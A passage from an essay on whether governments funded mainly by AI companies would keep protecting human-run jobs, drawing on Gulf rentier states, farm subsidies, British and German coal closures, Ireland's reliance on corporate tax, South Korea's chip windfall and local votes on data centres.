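Government jobs came fourth, and the result was so uncertain that they may have had no effect. Gengler and colleagues think Qataris prefer benefits that everyone receives to more valuable ones that may depend on connections. A senior government post is worth far more than free electricity, but most people will never get one.

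In 2017 researchers asked 788 Qataris which of four ways to close a budget deficit would be most acceptable if each cost citizens the same in total. Thirty percent chose new taxes on goods and services, 23% chose cuts to allowances, and 12% chose paying for water and electricity. Only 7% chose lower salaries for Qataris in the public sector, and 27% rejected all four.

In the first survey, people ranked government jobs only fourth, but in the second, respondents were very reluctant to cut public salaries. The most likely explanation is that the first survey asked about job opportunities and the second about pay that many respondents or their relatives were already receiving. If so, a government would meet far more resistance for cutting the wages of people in protected jobs than for hiring fewer new workers.

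Qataris were also surprisingly willing to pay tax, given that classical rentier-state theory assumes citizens of oil-funded states expect not to be taxed. Richer Qataris were more willing than poorer ones, and Gengler and colleagues suggest this may be because they expect to get more of the money back through their connections. Poorer people between the ages of 27 and 50 were more likely than richer people of that age to reject every option, perhaps because they had gained less from the boom years.

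Qatar is so rich that its citizens' choices may not generalize well to other countries. But the experiment suggests a practical weakness in reserving jobs for people. A reserved job directly benefits only the person who holds it, so voters who had to choose might defend a human-run school because it serves every family that uses it, and care much less about how many people it employed.

### Who sets the terms?

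The Gulf states are strong evidence that a government will not soon abandon people whose work it does not need. Kuwait's rulers began sharing out oil money in the early 1950s. In Oman, left-wing movements had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s, but the government kept providing generous public services. Eibl and Hertog explain that such programmes are hard to reverse, partly because cutting them gives opponents something to rally around.

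People in sheltered jobs can also defend them through politics. Herb's *A Nation of Bureaucrats* describes a Kuwaiti parliament that reflected the interests of citizens on the state's payroll. It was then by far the strongest parliament in the Gulf, and many people saw it as an obstacle to the growth of private business. But private firms outside the oil industry paid little tax, so holding them back cost the treasury very little. If protected workers held back AI firms, they would be obstructing the state's main source of money, so a government would have much more reason to resist them.

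Kuwait's public employees have never had that kind of conflict with the oil industry, and they have little power over it. If ministry clerks stopped work, the public would notice, but the oil would keep flowing and the government would keep its revenue. MERIP (2014), a publication on Middle Eastern politics, describes Kuwaitis as relating to the state "primarily as economic dependents". They can still threaten unrest, but a government with AI police and soldiers might fear that less.

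Rents can therefore pay to protect jobs for decades, but the people in those jobs are receiving state support, and their work gives them little say over its terms. In the Gulf, those terms have depended mostly on the price of oil and on how much the rulers feared their people.

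## Do shrinking sectors lose political protection or gain it?

Like the Gulf monarchies, rich democracies have spent decades supporting workers they could have done without. The clearest example is their farmers, who gained government support for several decades after the Second World War, even though farming shrinks as a share of the economy as a country grows richer. If a sector's political strength depended on its economic weight, farmers should have gradually lost support.

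*The political economy of agricultural protection* (Anderson, Hayami and colleagues, 1986) examined how farm protection grew in East Asia and compared it with protection elsewhere. Zietz and Valdes call its growth in Korea and Taiwan "unprecedented in history", and say it brought both to levels like those of Japan and the European Community. More recently, China's support for its farmers also grew, from 5% of their receipts in 2000–02 to 13% in 2022–24, according to the OECD. India, which is much poorer, still holds down the prices its farmers receive to keep food cheap.

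Government policies still support farmers heavily in some rich countries. According to the OECD, this support exceeded 40% of farm receipts in Norway, Iceland, Switzerland and Korea in 2021–23, and was 33% in Japan.

But the long rise in farm support has ended in most places. The OECD's *Overview of agricultural policies and support* (2025) shows that producer support in OECD countries fell from 28% of farm receipts in 2000–02 to 13% in 2022–24. The share fell partly because the value of farm output grew. Before adjusting for inflation, total support in those countries was 5% higher in 2020–24 than in the previous decade, so its real value probably fell. Governments also cut some of the most generous programmes after rounds of trade negotiations. In the 1980s, support made up 70 to 80% of what rice, milk and sugar producers received, levels the OECD describes as unsustainable.

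Farming therefore disproves the idea that a sector always loses support as it shrinks. It doesn't show that support keeps growing for ever.

### How farmers gained from being few

Anderson and Tyers build on the work of the economist Mancur Olson to explain the growth of farm protection. Olson argued that large groups struggle to defend a common interest because each member can leave the work to others and still share the benefit. Small groups organise more easily because each member has more at stake and notices when others do nothing.

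Suppose a country has 20 million taxpayers and a million farmers, and pays each farmer $2,000 a year. The subsidy costs $2 billion, or $100 per taxpayer. Later, only 100,000 farmers remain, and the government pays each $10,000 a year. Each farmer now has five times as much reason to fight for the subsidy, but it costs each taxpayer only $50. Higher food prices also hurt families less as they grow richer, because they spend a smaller share of their income on food.

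Farmers also had a stronger motive to ask for help. *Japan's Agricultural Policy and Protection Growth* describes how rapid industrial growth emptied Japanese villages and left rural incomes behind urban ones. Farmers lobbied for protection so that the public would share the cost of this change. Workers threatened by AI would have the same motive, especially if the change came quickly.

Much of the cost of farm support is also hard to see. More than half of the help producers receive in the 54 countries the OECD covers comes from tariffs and other policies that keep domestic prices above world prices. Shoppers pay for this in their food bills, so it doesn't appear as government spending. Direct budget support to agriculture averaged only 0.4% of GDP in 2024, according to the OECD. The cost of protection by exclusion would be similarly hard to see.

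### Why losers lobby harder

Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud (2007) observe in *Entry and Asymmetric Lobbying* that the most protected sectors in the United States and Europe have all been in decline for decades. These include agriculture, textiles, clothing, footwear, steel and shipbuilding. This is puzzling, because a growing industry has more money to spend on lobbying, and politicians should value its money just as much as a declining one's.

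Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud's explanation depends on the cost of entering an industry. Suppose a clothing factory costs $10 million to set up, and the owner can't get that money back by selling the equipment. In a growing market, firms keep opening factories until each one is worth about $10 million. If the owners then lobby for and win a subsidy that raises the value to $12 million, other firms build more factories and competition pushes the value back down, so the owners gain nothing lasting from the lobbying they paid for.

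In a declining market, the same factory might be worth only $6 million. A subsidy could raise that to $9 million without attracting competitors, because a new factory would still cost more than it was worth. The owners would keep the whole gain, so they would have more reason to lobby.

Direct evidence for this mechanism is thin. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud cite early work on American data in which a fall in demand by itself had no clear effect on lobbying. In some versions of the analysis, it was associated with more lobbying in industries where firms could not recover their investments.

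Workers can have unrecoverable investments too, such as years of training, so the theory could apply to a protected human sector. But few people want to open a factory in a dying industry, whereas many might want a protected job if AI had taken most of the others. Displaced workers would retrain as teachers and carers, and their competition would push down pay or leave some of them without posts. Existing workers could prevent this by limiting entry, for example through licences. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud expect groups that can keep newcomers out to lobby harder for protection, and cite medicine as a profession with such control. But in an economy with few other jobs, everyone the licences kept out would have a reason to oppose the protection.

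Sympathy may also help declining industries. The economist Anne Krueger suggested that people care more about specific individuals than about people they cannot identify. When a government rescues a steelworks, the public can see whose jobs it has saved but cannot yet know who would have worked in a new industry.

Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud doubt that compassion is enough to explain why governments protect shrinking sectors. The real wages of unskilled American workers fell substantially in the 1980s, but only a small share of them got government support, mainly in well-organised sectors such as clothing. To stay protected, a human-run sector would therefore need organisations to defend it as well as public affection.

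### Protection that slows a decline

Winning protection does not usually stop an industry from shrinking. In 1982 the economist Arye Hillman modelled a politician who wants support from both producers and consumers. The politician helps a declining industry only partly, because each further rise in prices loses more support among consumers, so the industry still shrinks.

Hillman and James Cassing later studied why an industry like this may eventually collapse. As it loses firms and workers, it also loses political influence, until it may no longer be able to win the protection it needs to survive. Being small can help a group organise, as Olson argued, but a group can also become too small to have much political influence.

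Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud reach a similar result when they assume that demand for an industry's output keeps falling. The industry wins protection but continues to shrink and, under reasonable assumptions, disappears, though later than it would have without lobbying. The shield could follow the same course, with generous terms for the remaining human workers at every stage while their number fell towards zero.

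### Two coal industries

British and German coal mining show how much the speed of such a decline can vary. Each industry employed about 600,000 people around the late 1950s, when imported coal became much cheaper than coal from deep European mines. *The UK's Transition from Coal* (Fothergill) gives the British employment figures in the table below. *German Just Transition* (Furnaro, Herpich and colleagues, 2021) gives most of the German ones, which cover hard coal only. The 2007 figure is calculated from the World Resources Institute's *Germany*, according to which the Ruhr's 24,000 coal workers made up three-quarters of the country's mining workforce. *Varieties of coal-fired power phase-out across Europe* (Rentier, Lelieveldt and Kramer) gives the figures for government aid.

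| | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs before the steep decline | 607,000 (1960) | over 600,000 (1957) |
| Jobs about ten years later | 290,000 (1970) | 280,000 (1967) |
| Jobs in later years | 237,000 (1980), 49,000 (1990), 11,000 (2000) | about 32,000 (2007) |
| Government aid per miner around 1990 | $38,000 | almost $90,000 |
| Last deep mine closed | 2015 | 2018 |

Both industries lost more than half their jobs in the first decade or so, so the early German subsidies seem less protective than their reputation suggests. The two countries diverged most sharply in the 1980s.

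In 1981 the British government planned to close 23 pits, but backed down when the miners went on strike. The Ecologist's *An unjust transition* describes how the government then prepared for a bigger strike by stockpiling coal and coordinating the police, and waited until after the 1983 election. When it announced more closures in 1984, most miners walked out. The state-owned coal industry employed 171,000 miners at 170 collieries at the time, according to Channel 4. The miners lost after a year on strike. *Colliery Closures and the Decline of the UK Coal Industry* (Glyn and Machin, 1997) found that over the next ten years British Coal closed more than 90% of its pits and cut its workforce by a similar proportion.

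Margaret Thatcher was prime minister during both disputes, and the number of miners had not collapsed between the first and the second. The biggest change was that by the second dispute, the country could manage for a long time without their work. If protected teachers or nurses went on strike, AI that could already do their jobs would serve the same purpose as the coal stockpile without running out.

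Germany's approach was much more expensive. Brauers, Oei and Walk, in *Comparing coal phase-out pathways*, put subsidies for hard coal at €295 billion between 1958 and 2008. Oei (2020) gives a total of at least €330 billion, including indirect subsidies.

For two decades, a levy on electricity bills paid for much of this. Power companies agreed to burn German coal and received compensation for not buying cheaper imports. By the mid-1990s the levy made up about 8.5% of the price of electricity and raised about €3 billion a year. In 1994 Germany's constitutional court ruled it unconstitutional, and the cost moved into government budgets. Federal subsidies then fell from €4.4 billion in 1998 to €3.4 billion in 2002, although the state of North Rhine-Westphalia, where most of the mines were, increased its own funding to offset the cuts. In 2003 the state guaranteed production of 20 million tonnes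 a year, but the federal government overruled it and set the target at 16 million because money was short.

This fits the idea that governments find it harder to defend a subsidy once it appears in a budget. But the timing may be partly a coincidence, since German coal was becoming harder to justify anyway.

In 2007 the federal government announced that the subsidies would end in 2018, and signed an agreement with the coal companies, the unions and the states on how to manage the closures. European Union competition rules were also an obstacle to further aid. Furnaro and colleagues report that none of the miners became unemployed directly, because they all retired early or moved to other work. The government protected the existing miners but did not preserve mining jobs for later workers.

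### Why did Germany keep paying?

Coal mining cost both governments money, so both had a financial reason to close the mines, and the difference in public finances cannot explain why Germany was so much more patient. Germany kept paying for about six decades, until 2018, whereas a government that simply favoured the activities that funded it would have stopped long before. This is strong evidence that a democracy can act against its narrow financial interest for a very long time.

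Rentier and colleagues attribute much of the difference to political institutions. German miners' leaders typically belonged to the Social Democratic Party and often sat in the federal and state parliaments. North Rhine-Westphalia was one of Germany's most powerful states, and its towns owned a large stake in RWE, a major power company. The German political system also gave unions and regional governments many chances to delay a decision. In Britain, a single party with a parliamentary majority could push closures through, and Thatcher's government wanted to reduce the unions' power as well as the cost of coal.

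British power companies could also switch to North Sea gas. In the 1990s, gas-fired power stations replaced about 40 million tonnes of coal a year. This helps explain why so few of the mines that survived the strike lasted until 2000, but not why the miners lost the strike. Both countries could import cheap coal. With only two cases and so many differences between them, we can't tell how much each difference mattered.

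A small industry can still win protection if it has political connections, as coal did in Spain. The country had about 5,000 coal miners by 2009, down from 45,000 in 1990, and its power companies overwhelmingly preferred imported coal. But the prime minister, José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, came from the mining region of León, and his government required ten power stations to burn fixed amounts of Spanish coal from 2011. Three large energy companies and the region of Galicia challenged the decree and lost. Spain nevertheless decided in 2018 to close most of its mines.

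*Western Europe's Long Retreat from Coal and Implications for Energy Trade* (Steenblik and Mateo, 2020) describes how subsidised coal mining disappeared from one country after another across most of Western Europe. By the end of 2019, only Norway, Spain and Britain still mined hard coal in the region, in small amounts. Political protection greatly affected how miners lived through the decline but had very little effect on whether the industry survived.

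Abandoning the British miners also cost the government money. Fothergill finds that the coalfields eventually gained about as many jobs for men as the mines had lost, but that this took 20 or 30 years and many of the new jobs were poorly paid. The number of working-age men there who were neither working nor looking for work remained 150,000 higher than in the early 1980s. *Coal Transition in the United Kingdom*, by IDDRI and Climate Strategies, notes that many people in the former coalfields ended up on incapacity benefits. A government that stopped protecting a human-run sector would face a similar expense, perhaps a larger one, because the sector's workers would have fewer other jobs to find. The expense would deter the government less if it already paid every citizen an income.

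### Would protected workers fare like farmers or like miners?

These cases suggest four conditions that help a small sector keep its protection: votes where they can sway elections, public sympathy, low cost, and no powerful rival for its customers or resources. No one has tested this list on a protected human-run sector, and such a sector would meet some conditions better than others.

Teachers and carers are spread across every constituency, so they could not dominate one region as miners did, and a party would be unlikely to win or lose a particular seat over their jobs alone. But they are numerous, many already belong to unions, and every politician has some of them as voters. Workers in smaller protected sectors, such as human-run newspapers, would have neither the numbers of teachers nor the regional strength of miners.

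Public sympathy would probably be strongest for work that people see and value, such as teaching and nursing. Parents have a personal interest in their children's school that few Germans had in a coal mine. Human accountants or insurance clerks could expect much less sympathy, particularly from customers who had to pay more for their services.

Cost would be a bigger problem. The OECD puts total support for agriculture at 0.89% of GDP across the countries it covers. Suppose a protected human sector employed a tenth of a country's workers at average pay, and wages made up half of national income. The sector's wages would then be 5% of national income. If AI could do the same work for almost nothing, keeping people in those jobs would cost nearly that much, or more than five times as much as farm support. The cost would fall as a share of national income if the AI-run economy grew faster than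 the sector's wages, as in the earlier worked example. Until then, it would be too large for taxpayers to overlook.

A protected human sector might use little that AI firms want. A primary school uses some land and electricity, but far less than a farm or a factory, and AI firms would have little use for its teachers' labour. The conflict would be over customers whom the law required to use human providers.

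Farmers have faced weaker opponents than domestic AI firms would be. The producers that tariffs keep out are mostly foreign, so they can't vote in the country imposing the tariff and pay little tax there. Food tariffs also raise $22 billion a year for governments in OECD countries. German miners were opposed for a time by domestic power companies that wanted cheaper coal, but the government paid those companies to accept the arrangement. Domestic AI firms would be much harder to exclude or compensate, because the government would be relying on their taxes to fund its other spending.

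## What do governments do when a few large companies fund them?

A company that pays a large share of a country's taxes has more influence over the government if it can take its business elsewhere. Bates and Lien (1985) explain in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government* that a government in need of money may offer taxpayers policies they like so that they pay willingly. Taxpayers who can move their assets more easily can get a better bargain.

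Bates and Lien base their model on the rise of parliaments in Western Europe. Merchants could hide silver or ship goods to another port, which landowners couldn't do with their fields, so rulers had to give merchants a reason to stay and pay taxes. Bates and Lien conclude that a government's need for revenue can let particular parts of the private sector gain control over public policy.

### A merchant and a landowner

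Suppose a merchant and a landowner each earn 100 a year, and their ruler taxes both at 30%. A neighbouring city charges merchants only 20%, and moving there would cost the merchant 5 a year. The merchant would keep 70 by staying and 75 by moving, so the ruler has to offer the merchant something to stay. The ruler could cut the merchant's tax to 24%, or build a road that the merchant wants through the landowner's fields. The road would be worth 6 a year to the merchant and cost the landowner 8 a year in lost crops.

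| What the ruler does | Tax from the merchant | Tax from the landowner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so the merchant leaves | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Cuts the merchant's tax to 24% | 24 | 30 | 54 |
| Builds the road | 30 | 27.6 | 57.6 |

Ignoring construction costs, the ruler collects the most by building the road, even though the landowner loses more than the merchant gains. The landowner can complain but cannot move the land elsewhere. The ruler would prefer the tax cut only if the road cost the landowner more than 20, which is over three times what it was worth to the merchant.

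AI firms could be in the merchant's position and protected workers in the landowner's. A teacher can emigrate, but would have to leave behind family, friends and perhaps a professional licence. The equivalent of the road would be the right to sell AI teaching in a market that the law had closed. Bates and Lien wrote about taxpayers in general, so applying their model to protected sectors is an inference. The model goes beyond the argument that governments favour whoever funds them by predicting that a mobile taxpayer will get more than an immobile one who pays the same amount.

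The merchant's power depends on having somewhere better to go. If the neighbouring city also charged 30%, the merchant would gain nothing by moving, and the ruler could leave the fields alone.

### Which parts of an AI company can leave?

An AI company can copy a trained model to another country in hours. It can also assign the rights to the model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and have its other subsidiaries pay to use it. Data centres are much harder to move, because their owners would have to leave behind the building and a grid connection that may have taken years to get.

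Economists and political scientists have long argued that a company loses bargaining power once it makes an investment it cannot easily move. In the "obsolescing bargain" model, which Raymond Vernon proposed in 1971, a government offers generous terms to attract a foreign company, then demands more once the company has built its mine or factory. But Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) argue that the terms do not always get worse for the company, because multinationals keep bargaining for favourable policies after they arrive.

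Data centres fit the older model only in part. The building may last for decades, but the chips inside become outdated within a few years, so the owner must repeatedly decide whether to install the next generation in the same place. A government that raised taxes sharply might keep the building but gradually lose the equipment that made it worth taxing.

A company's influence over a government probably depends on what the government taxes. A national government that taxes profits, such as Ireland's, has more reason to worry about companies leaving than a county that taxes buildings and machines, such as Loudoun County in Virginia.

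### Why Ireland turned down €13 billion

Ireland collected almost €33 billion in corporation tax in 2025, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Irish corporate tax income surges 17 percent* (2026). That was about 24% of the year's total tax receipts, which The Irish Times' *State’s total tax revenue has doubled since 2015* (2026) puts at €137 billion. This share is roughly twice what Drago and Laine give for the average OECD country, and not far below the 30% of revenue they say Norway gets from oil.

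In *More concentration, more risk* (2026), economist Brian Cronin of the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, the state's independent budget watchdog, estimates that three corporate groups paid 46% of Ireland's corporation tax in 2024, or roughly €13 billion. He also finds that two technology companies have been among the top three payers every year since 2017, and that together they paid almost €11 billion in 2024. *US firms Apple, Microsoft and Eli Lilly paid almost 50%* (Irish Times, 2026) names the three groups. If they paid the same share of corporation tax in 2025, they supplied about a ninth of Ireland's total tax revenue.

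The clearest sign that this dependence affected policy is a long dispute over Apple's taxes. In 2016 the European Commission decided that Ireland had given Apple illegal tax advantages and ordered it to recover up to €13 billion, plus interest. That was more than Ireland then collected in corporate tax from all companies in a year. Ireland joined Apple in fighting the order, and a lower EU court sided with them in 2020. In September 2024 the EU's highest court overturned that ruling, and Ireland had to take the money.

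Ireland appealed, even though accepting the €13 billion would have brought in more revenue that year. It had spent decades attracting multinationals with low taxes and predictable rules, and it feared that a retrospective bill would damage that reputation. Bates and Lien's model predicts this kind of deference to mobile taxpayers. Ireland also had other reasons to appeal, including its belief that its tax officials had followed the law and its wish to keep the Commission out of national tax policy.

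The ruling did not drive the companies away. According to The Irish Times' *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through* (2026), Ireland collected a record €10.8 billion in corporation tax in November 2026, partly because technology companies earned more than expected and partly because a new top-up tax brings large companies' effective rate to at least 15%. Ireland had long defended a rate of 12.5% and accepted the higher minimum only as part of an international agreement. Cronin reports an estimate that the top-up tax could raise an extra €5 billion.

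Ireland could raise the tax safely because many other countries were doing the same, so companies had less to gain by moving. In both cases, outside pressure made the government collect more from its biggest taxpayers than it had wanted to. A country that depended on AI firms might find it easier to tax them under an international agreement than alone.

### What Ireland did with the money

Ireland's dependence on a few large companies for tax revenue has not made its government hold back spending on other people. The Irish Times' *Ifac accuses Government of ‘Jenga budgeting’ with spending increases* (2026) reports the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council's finding that spending, after allowing for tax changes, has grown by an average of 10% a year since 2022. Some of the growth came from overspending on work that people do. The council's *Fiscal Assessment Report* (2026) finds that acute hospitals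 overspent by an average of €1.2 billion a year from 2023 to 2025, and that education was already over budget in 2026.

This is good evidence that a democracy can use tax from a few large companies to support schools and hospitals. But Ireland is only a partial test, because its government still depends mostly on its people, many of whom work for the same companies. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council estimates that US multinationals directly employ around 220,000 people in Ireland, so the government collects income tax from the staff as well as corporation tax from their employers. An AI-run firm might pay as much corporation tax with hardly any staff.

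This revenue is also less reliable than the spending it funds. Ireland expects a surplus of €8.7 billion in 2026. The watchdog calculates that without the corporation tax that the Department of Finance counts as windfall, Ireland would instead run a deficit of €11.3 billion, rising to almost €21 billion by 2030. Losing only the €13 billion that the top three groups paid in 2024 would turn the 2026 surplus into a deficit of more than €4 billion, before counting any loss of income tax from their employees.

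In a worse case, Ireland's corporation tax receipts would fall to €11.8 billion, their level in 2020. Bloomberg Tax's *Ireland Warns of Large Deficit if Corporate Tax Receipts Shrink* (2025) reports a government warning that this could produce a deficit of nearly €30 billion by 2030. The hospitals and schools that gained from the boom would then compete for much less money. A protected human-run sector could lose funding in the same way, even under a government that never chose to favour AI firms over nurses.

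Ireland created savings funds to reduce this risk, including the Future Ireland Fund for long-term costs such as pensions and another for infrastructure and climate projects. But the watchdog finds that the government plans to save only about €1 in every €6 of corporation tax and spend the rest. The planned surpluses are too small to cover the payments into the funds, so the government will have to borrow some of the money. In 2029, for example, it plans to add about €17 billion to its three funds while running a surplus of less than €2 billion.

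The plans got slightly worse in the next budget. The Irish Times' *Budget puts public finances on worse trajectory, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the government intended to spend about €6 of every €7 it collected in corporation tax. Bloomberg Tax's *Irish Finance Minister Reassures Watchdog of Corporate Tax Plan* (2025) reports that finance minister Simon Harris had defended an earlier package, saying it would help pay for critical infrastructure and replace temporary measures. Harris may be right that Ireland needs the infrastructure, but each permanent commitment makes the country more dependent on the companies whose taxes pay for it.

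Ireland also shows that a government can refuse technology companies something they want. Data centres used 22% of the country's electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015. With electricity scarce, an effective moratorium kept new data centres out of the Dublin area for several years, until late 2025. But this probably put little tax revenue at risk, because Apple and Microsoft can book profits in Ireland without building another data centre in Dublin.

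### Who gets South Korea's chip money?

South Korea has a newer windfall that comes directly from AI. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix make memory chips for AI data centres and reported operating profits of 146.7 trillion and 98.2 trillion won, respectively, for the first half of 2026. *Chip boom set to push Korea's excess tax revenue above $37 billion* (Jun, 2026) reports that the government expected to collect over 50 trillion won more tax in 2026 than it had projected earlier in the year.

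The government does not yet depend on chipmakers for its revenue. From January to July, corporate tax from all companies came to 51.8 trillion won, or 19% of national tax revenue, while income tax brought in 89.3 trillion. But much of the tax on the year's record profits was not yet due, and politicians were already arguing over how to spend it.

The government's first plan, proposed in July, was a "future response fund" that would put money back into the industry that had supplied it by helping finance large AI and semiconductor projects. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *South Korea to use AI tax windfall to fund public projects*, the fund would also reduce inequality and help young people find housing and jobs or start companies. The announcement does not include a breakdown by purpose, so it is too early to tell whether the chip industry will get most of the money.

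The companies have not been able to dictate terms, either. Samsung and SK promised to invest a combined 4,755 trillion won, about $3 trillion, to support the government's plan to develop more of the country's regions, but they still faced demands to share their profits (Nam, 2026, *Chipmakers face pressure to share ‘excess profits’ despite investment pledge*). The obsolescing bargain model predicts that those demands will grow if the companies build the plants, because leaving will then be harder.

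Some politicians want to give part of the tax windfall directly to the public. In December 2026 the chairman of the ruling Democratic Party proposed a national dividend, the "K-Bonus", because household incomes were falling in real terms while chipmakers prospered. *Chip boom, shrinking incomes* (Kim, 2026) reports that the opposition People Power Party criticised the idea.

The K-Bonus would share the gains from AI without protecting anyone's work, so members of the public who want a share of the AI money do not necessarily want the government to protect human-run sectors.

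### Loudoun County's data centres

Loudoun County, outside Washington, DC, has the world's largest cluster of data centres. By 2025 they supplied more than a third of the revenue in the county's general fund, which pays for most local services. Much of this came from a tax on the computer equipment inside them.

The county used some of the money to cut its property tax rate from $1.285 per $100 of a home's value in 2011 to $0.805 in 2025. At those rates, the tax on a $700,000 house falls from $8,995 to $5,635. Actual bills fell by less, or rose, because home values increased, but the lower rate was still a large benefit to homeowners.

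It also made the county's dependence harder to undo. If data-centre revenue fell sharply, the county would have to cut services or raise homeowners' taxes steeply. Politicians can create this dependence without favouring a company, by using the taxes it pays to cut everyone else's. The same could happen in a country that replaced income tax with AI taxes. Voters might then oppose anything that threatened the companies funding their tax cut.

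So far, dependence has not made the county accept every new data centre. In March 2025 its elected board ended a rule that let developers build them in some areas without the board's approval. Each new proposal now needs a public hearing and a vote.

The rule change limits the industry's growth without closing the data centres that already fund the county. Limiting growth is easier than giving up existing revenue, and the owners of those data centres might even benefit from having fewer new competitors nearby. It is less clear what the board would do if these owners threatened to stop replacing their equipment.

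### Voters against data centres

Voters elsewhere have gone further. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They favoured limiting the industry in 40 of them. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that the approved measures included five complete bans and twelve partial ones. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centres and certain other developments.

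Data centres can bring a small town a lot of money, but voters still turned them down. These results are evidence against the claim that the promise of tax revenue is enough to win people over. Most of these places did not depend on data centres, so the votes do not show how a community would treat an industry that already paid for its schools. If Loudoun lost its data centres, it would have to replace money it already spends, which a town that rejects a proposed data centre does not have to do.

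The measures also came from places where opponents were unusually well organised. Byrne (2026), in *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*, counted 38 measures for the year as of September, nine of them purely advisory. Citizens' petitions had put 31 of the 38 on the ballot, and local governing bodies the other seven. A town whose residents welcomed its data centre would have had little reason to hold a vote. The near-unanimous result therefore exaggerates how widely Americans oppose data centres, though it is strong evidence that organised opposition can win.

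Officials and residents can disagree about revenue, as they did in Clarksville, Arkansas. In July 2026 the city council approved up to $55 billion in bonds for two data-centre projects, along with agreements for payments in place of taxes, without asking residents first. Residents then submitted 425 signatures against each decision to force a vote on 1 December, according to McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*.

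Workers in protected sectors could not count on the kind of public revolt that data centres provoke. Neighbours can oppose a data centre before construction starts because it is a large building planned for a particular place. A government can weaken job protections by leaving posts unfilled and quietly granting exemptions, which leaves voters no single decision to reverse.

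## Would elections hold a government to its promise once citizens pay little tax?

Citizens who pay little tax can still vote a government out. If millions of voters want schools staffed by people, a party that lets those schools decline gives its rivals an easy way to win, whoever funds the budget. This is the best reason to doubt that dependence on AI revenue would end the protection of human-run sectors.

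Most pensioners no longer earn wages, yet governments keep funding them, which shows how well voting can work. British governments, for example, have promised since 2011 to raise the state pension each year by price growth, wage growth or 2.5%, whichever is highest, and have kept that promise almost every year.

But pensioners have advantages that protected workers would lack. They paid in for decades, so other people think they have earned their pensions. If the state stopped paying, their children might have to support them. And nearly every worker expects to retire, whereas few voters expect to join any given protected profession, such as accounting.

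### Did people win the vote because the state needed them?

Kulveit and colleagues think elections get too much credit for making governments serve their people. They cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that states became more responsive because they relied on citizens for labour, taxes and military service. A state that needed skilled workers and a motivated army had good reason to build schools and extend political rights. They also cite the political scientist Margaret Levi, who argued that even collecting taxes depends on most people complying willingly. If AI removed these needs, elections might continue but have less and less influence on what governments do.

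Britain partly fits this account. In February 1918, with millions of men conscripted to fight in the First World War, Parliament gave the vote to almost all adult men and to many women. But the same law also ended a rule that barred people on poor relief from voting, even though they cost the state money.

Other cases fit Tilly's account less well. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, in peacetime and without asking them to fight. Swiss women worked and paid taxes for generations before they could vote in national elections in 1971. In the American South, state governments took the vote from most Black citizens around 1900, even though the region's farms depended on their labour. Being useful to the state was not enough to secure the vote, and some people won it with little of the leverage Tilly describes.

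Still, in these cases, the people with little leverage lived among others whom the state did need. The men in New Zealand's parliament who voted for women's suffrage answered to farmers, workers and taxpayers. None of these cases shows what happens when a government needs hardly anyone.

Gabon is a slightly closer case. From the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, income from natural resources averaged almost half of its GDP, so its people had little leverage as taxpayers. Yet in 1990, strikes and violent demonstrations by students and workers pushed President Bongo into political reforms, including multiparty politics. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, attribute the country's higher democracy score to these events and not to oil. But the reforms were limited, and strikes and riots might achieve much less against a government with automated workers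 and police.

Most of these cases are about how people gained the vote. People in a country with a protected human sector would probably already have the vote, and they could keep it even if the conditions that helped their ancestors win it have disappeared.

### Democracies that found oil

Wiens, Poast and Clark (2014), in *The Political Resource Curse*, argue that oil money should do little harm if it arrives after citizens have gained the power to hold their leaders to account. Using data on 166 countries, some of it going back to 1816, they find that dependence on natural resources makes autocracies less likely to become democratic but has no appreciable effect on whether democracies survive. Even doubling resource income relative to GDP made no clear difference to a democracy's chances of survival.

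This is more reassuring than Prichard and colleagues' estimate that democracies with very low tax reliance are much more likely to collapse. But Wiens and colleagues measure resource income relative to the economy, not to government revenue. Their estimate for a highly dependent democracy is also an extrapolation, because all the countries they class as highly dependent, with resource income averaging at least a quarter of GDP, are autocracies.

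Masi and Ricciuti examined 12 developing countries individually. Like Eibl and Hertog, they compared each one with a blend of similar countries, in this case countries without large oil discoveries. India's blend was mostly Japan and Costa Rica. They then tracked what happened after each country's oil discoveries peaked and the rate of new finds began to fall.

On average, democracy scores ended up 8% lower than in the comparison countries. The difference was much larger in Cameroon, which scored −4 on a scale from −10 to 10 when its comparison scored 6. India and Colombia were the only countries that had been highly democratic before the peak, and neither showed a clear effect.

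Drago and Laine rely on this study when they say that established democracies can escape the resource curse. It is weak evidence that a democracy funded by AI would escape it too, because neither of the study's democracies, India and Colombia, depended heavily on natural resources. Resource income in the years before the peak was about 2% of GDP in India and 7% in Colombia. The sample also leaves out rich oil producers such as Norway and Britain.

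Norway is a better test in some ways. Drago and Laine quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who points out that when Norway found oil, it already had a capable civil service, little corruption, an active press and a stable democracy dating from 1905. Those institutions seem to have worked, since Norway is still one of the world's most democratic countries. But by Drago and Laine's figure, about 70% of its government revenue comes from sources other than oil. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can handle large oil revenues while it still needs its taxpayers.

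Venezuela relied on oil more heavily. Smith and Waldner note that oil revenue arguably paid for decades of democracy there. That democracy later broke down under elected presidents. It's hard to say how much oil was to blame, but the case shows that a democracy can rely on resource revenue for decades and still break down.

### What if most people no longer earn a living in the market?

Aytaç, Mousseau and Örsün (2014), in *Why some countries are immune from the resource curse*, explain Norway's success differently. In economies where most people earn their living through contracts with strangers, such as employers and customers, they want a government that enforces those contracts fairly and have little need for a powerful patron. A leader who gains control of oil revenue can use it to buy loyalty in economies where people depend on personal connections to get a share of the state's money.

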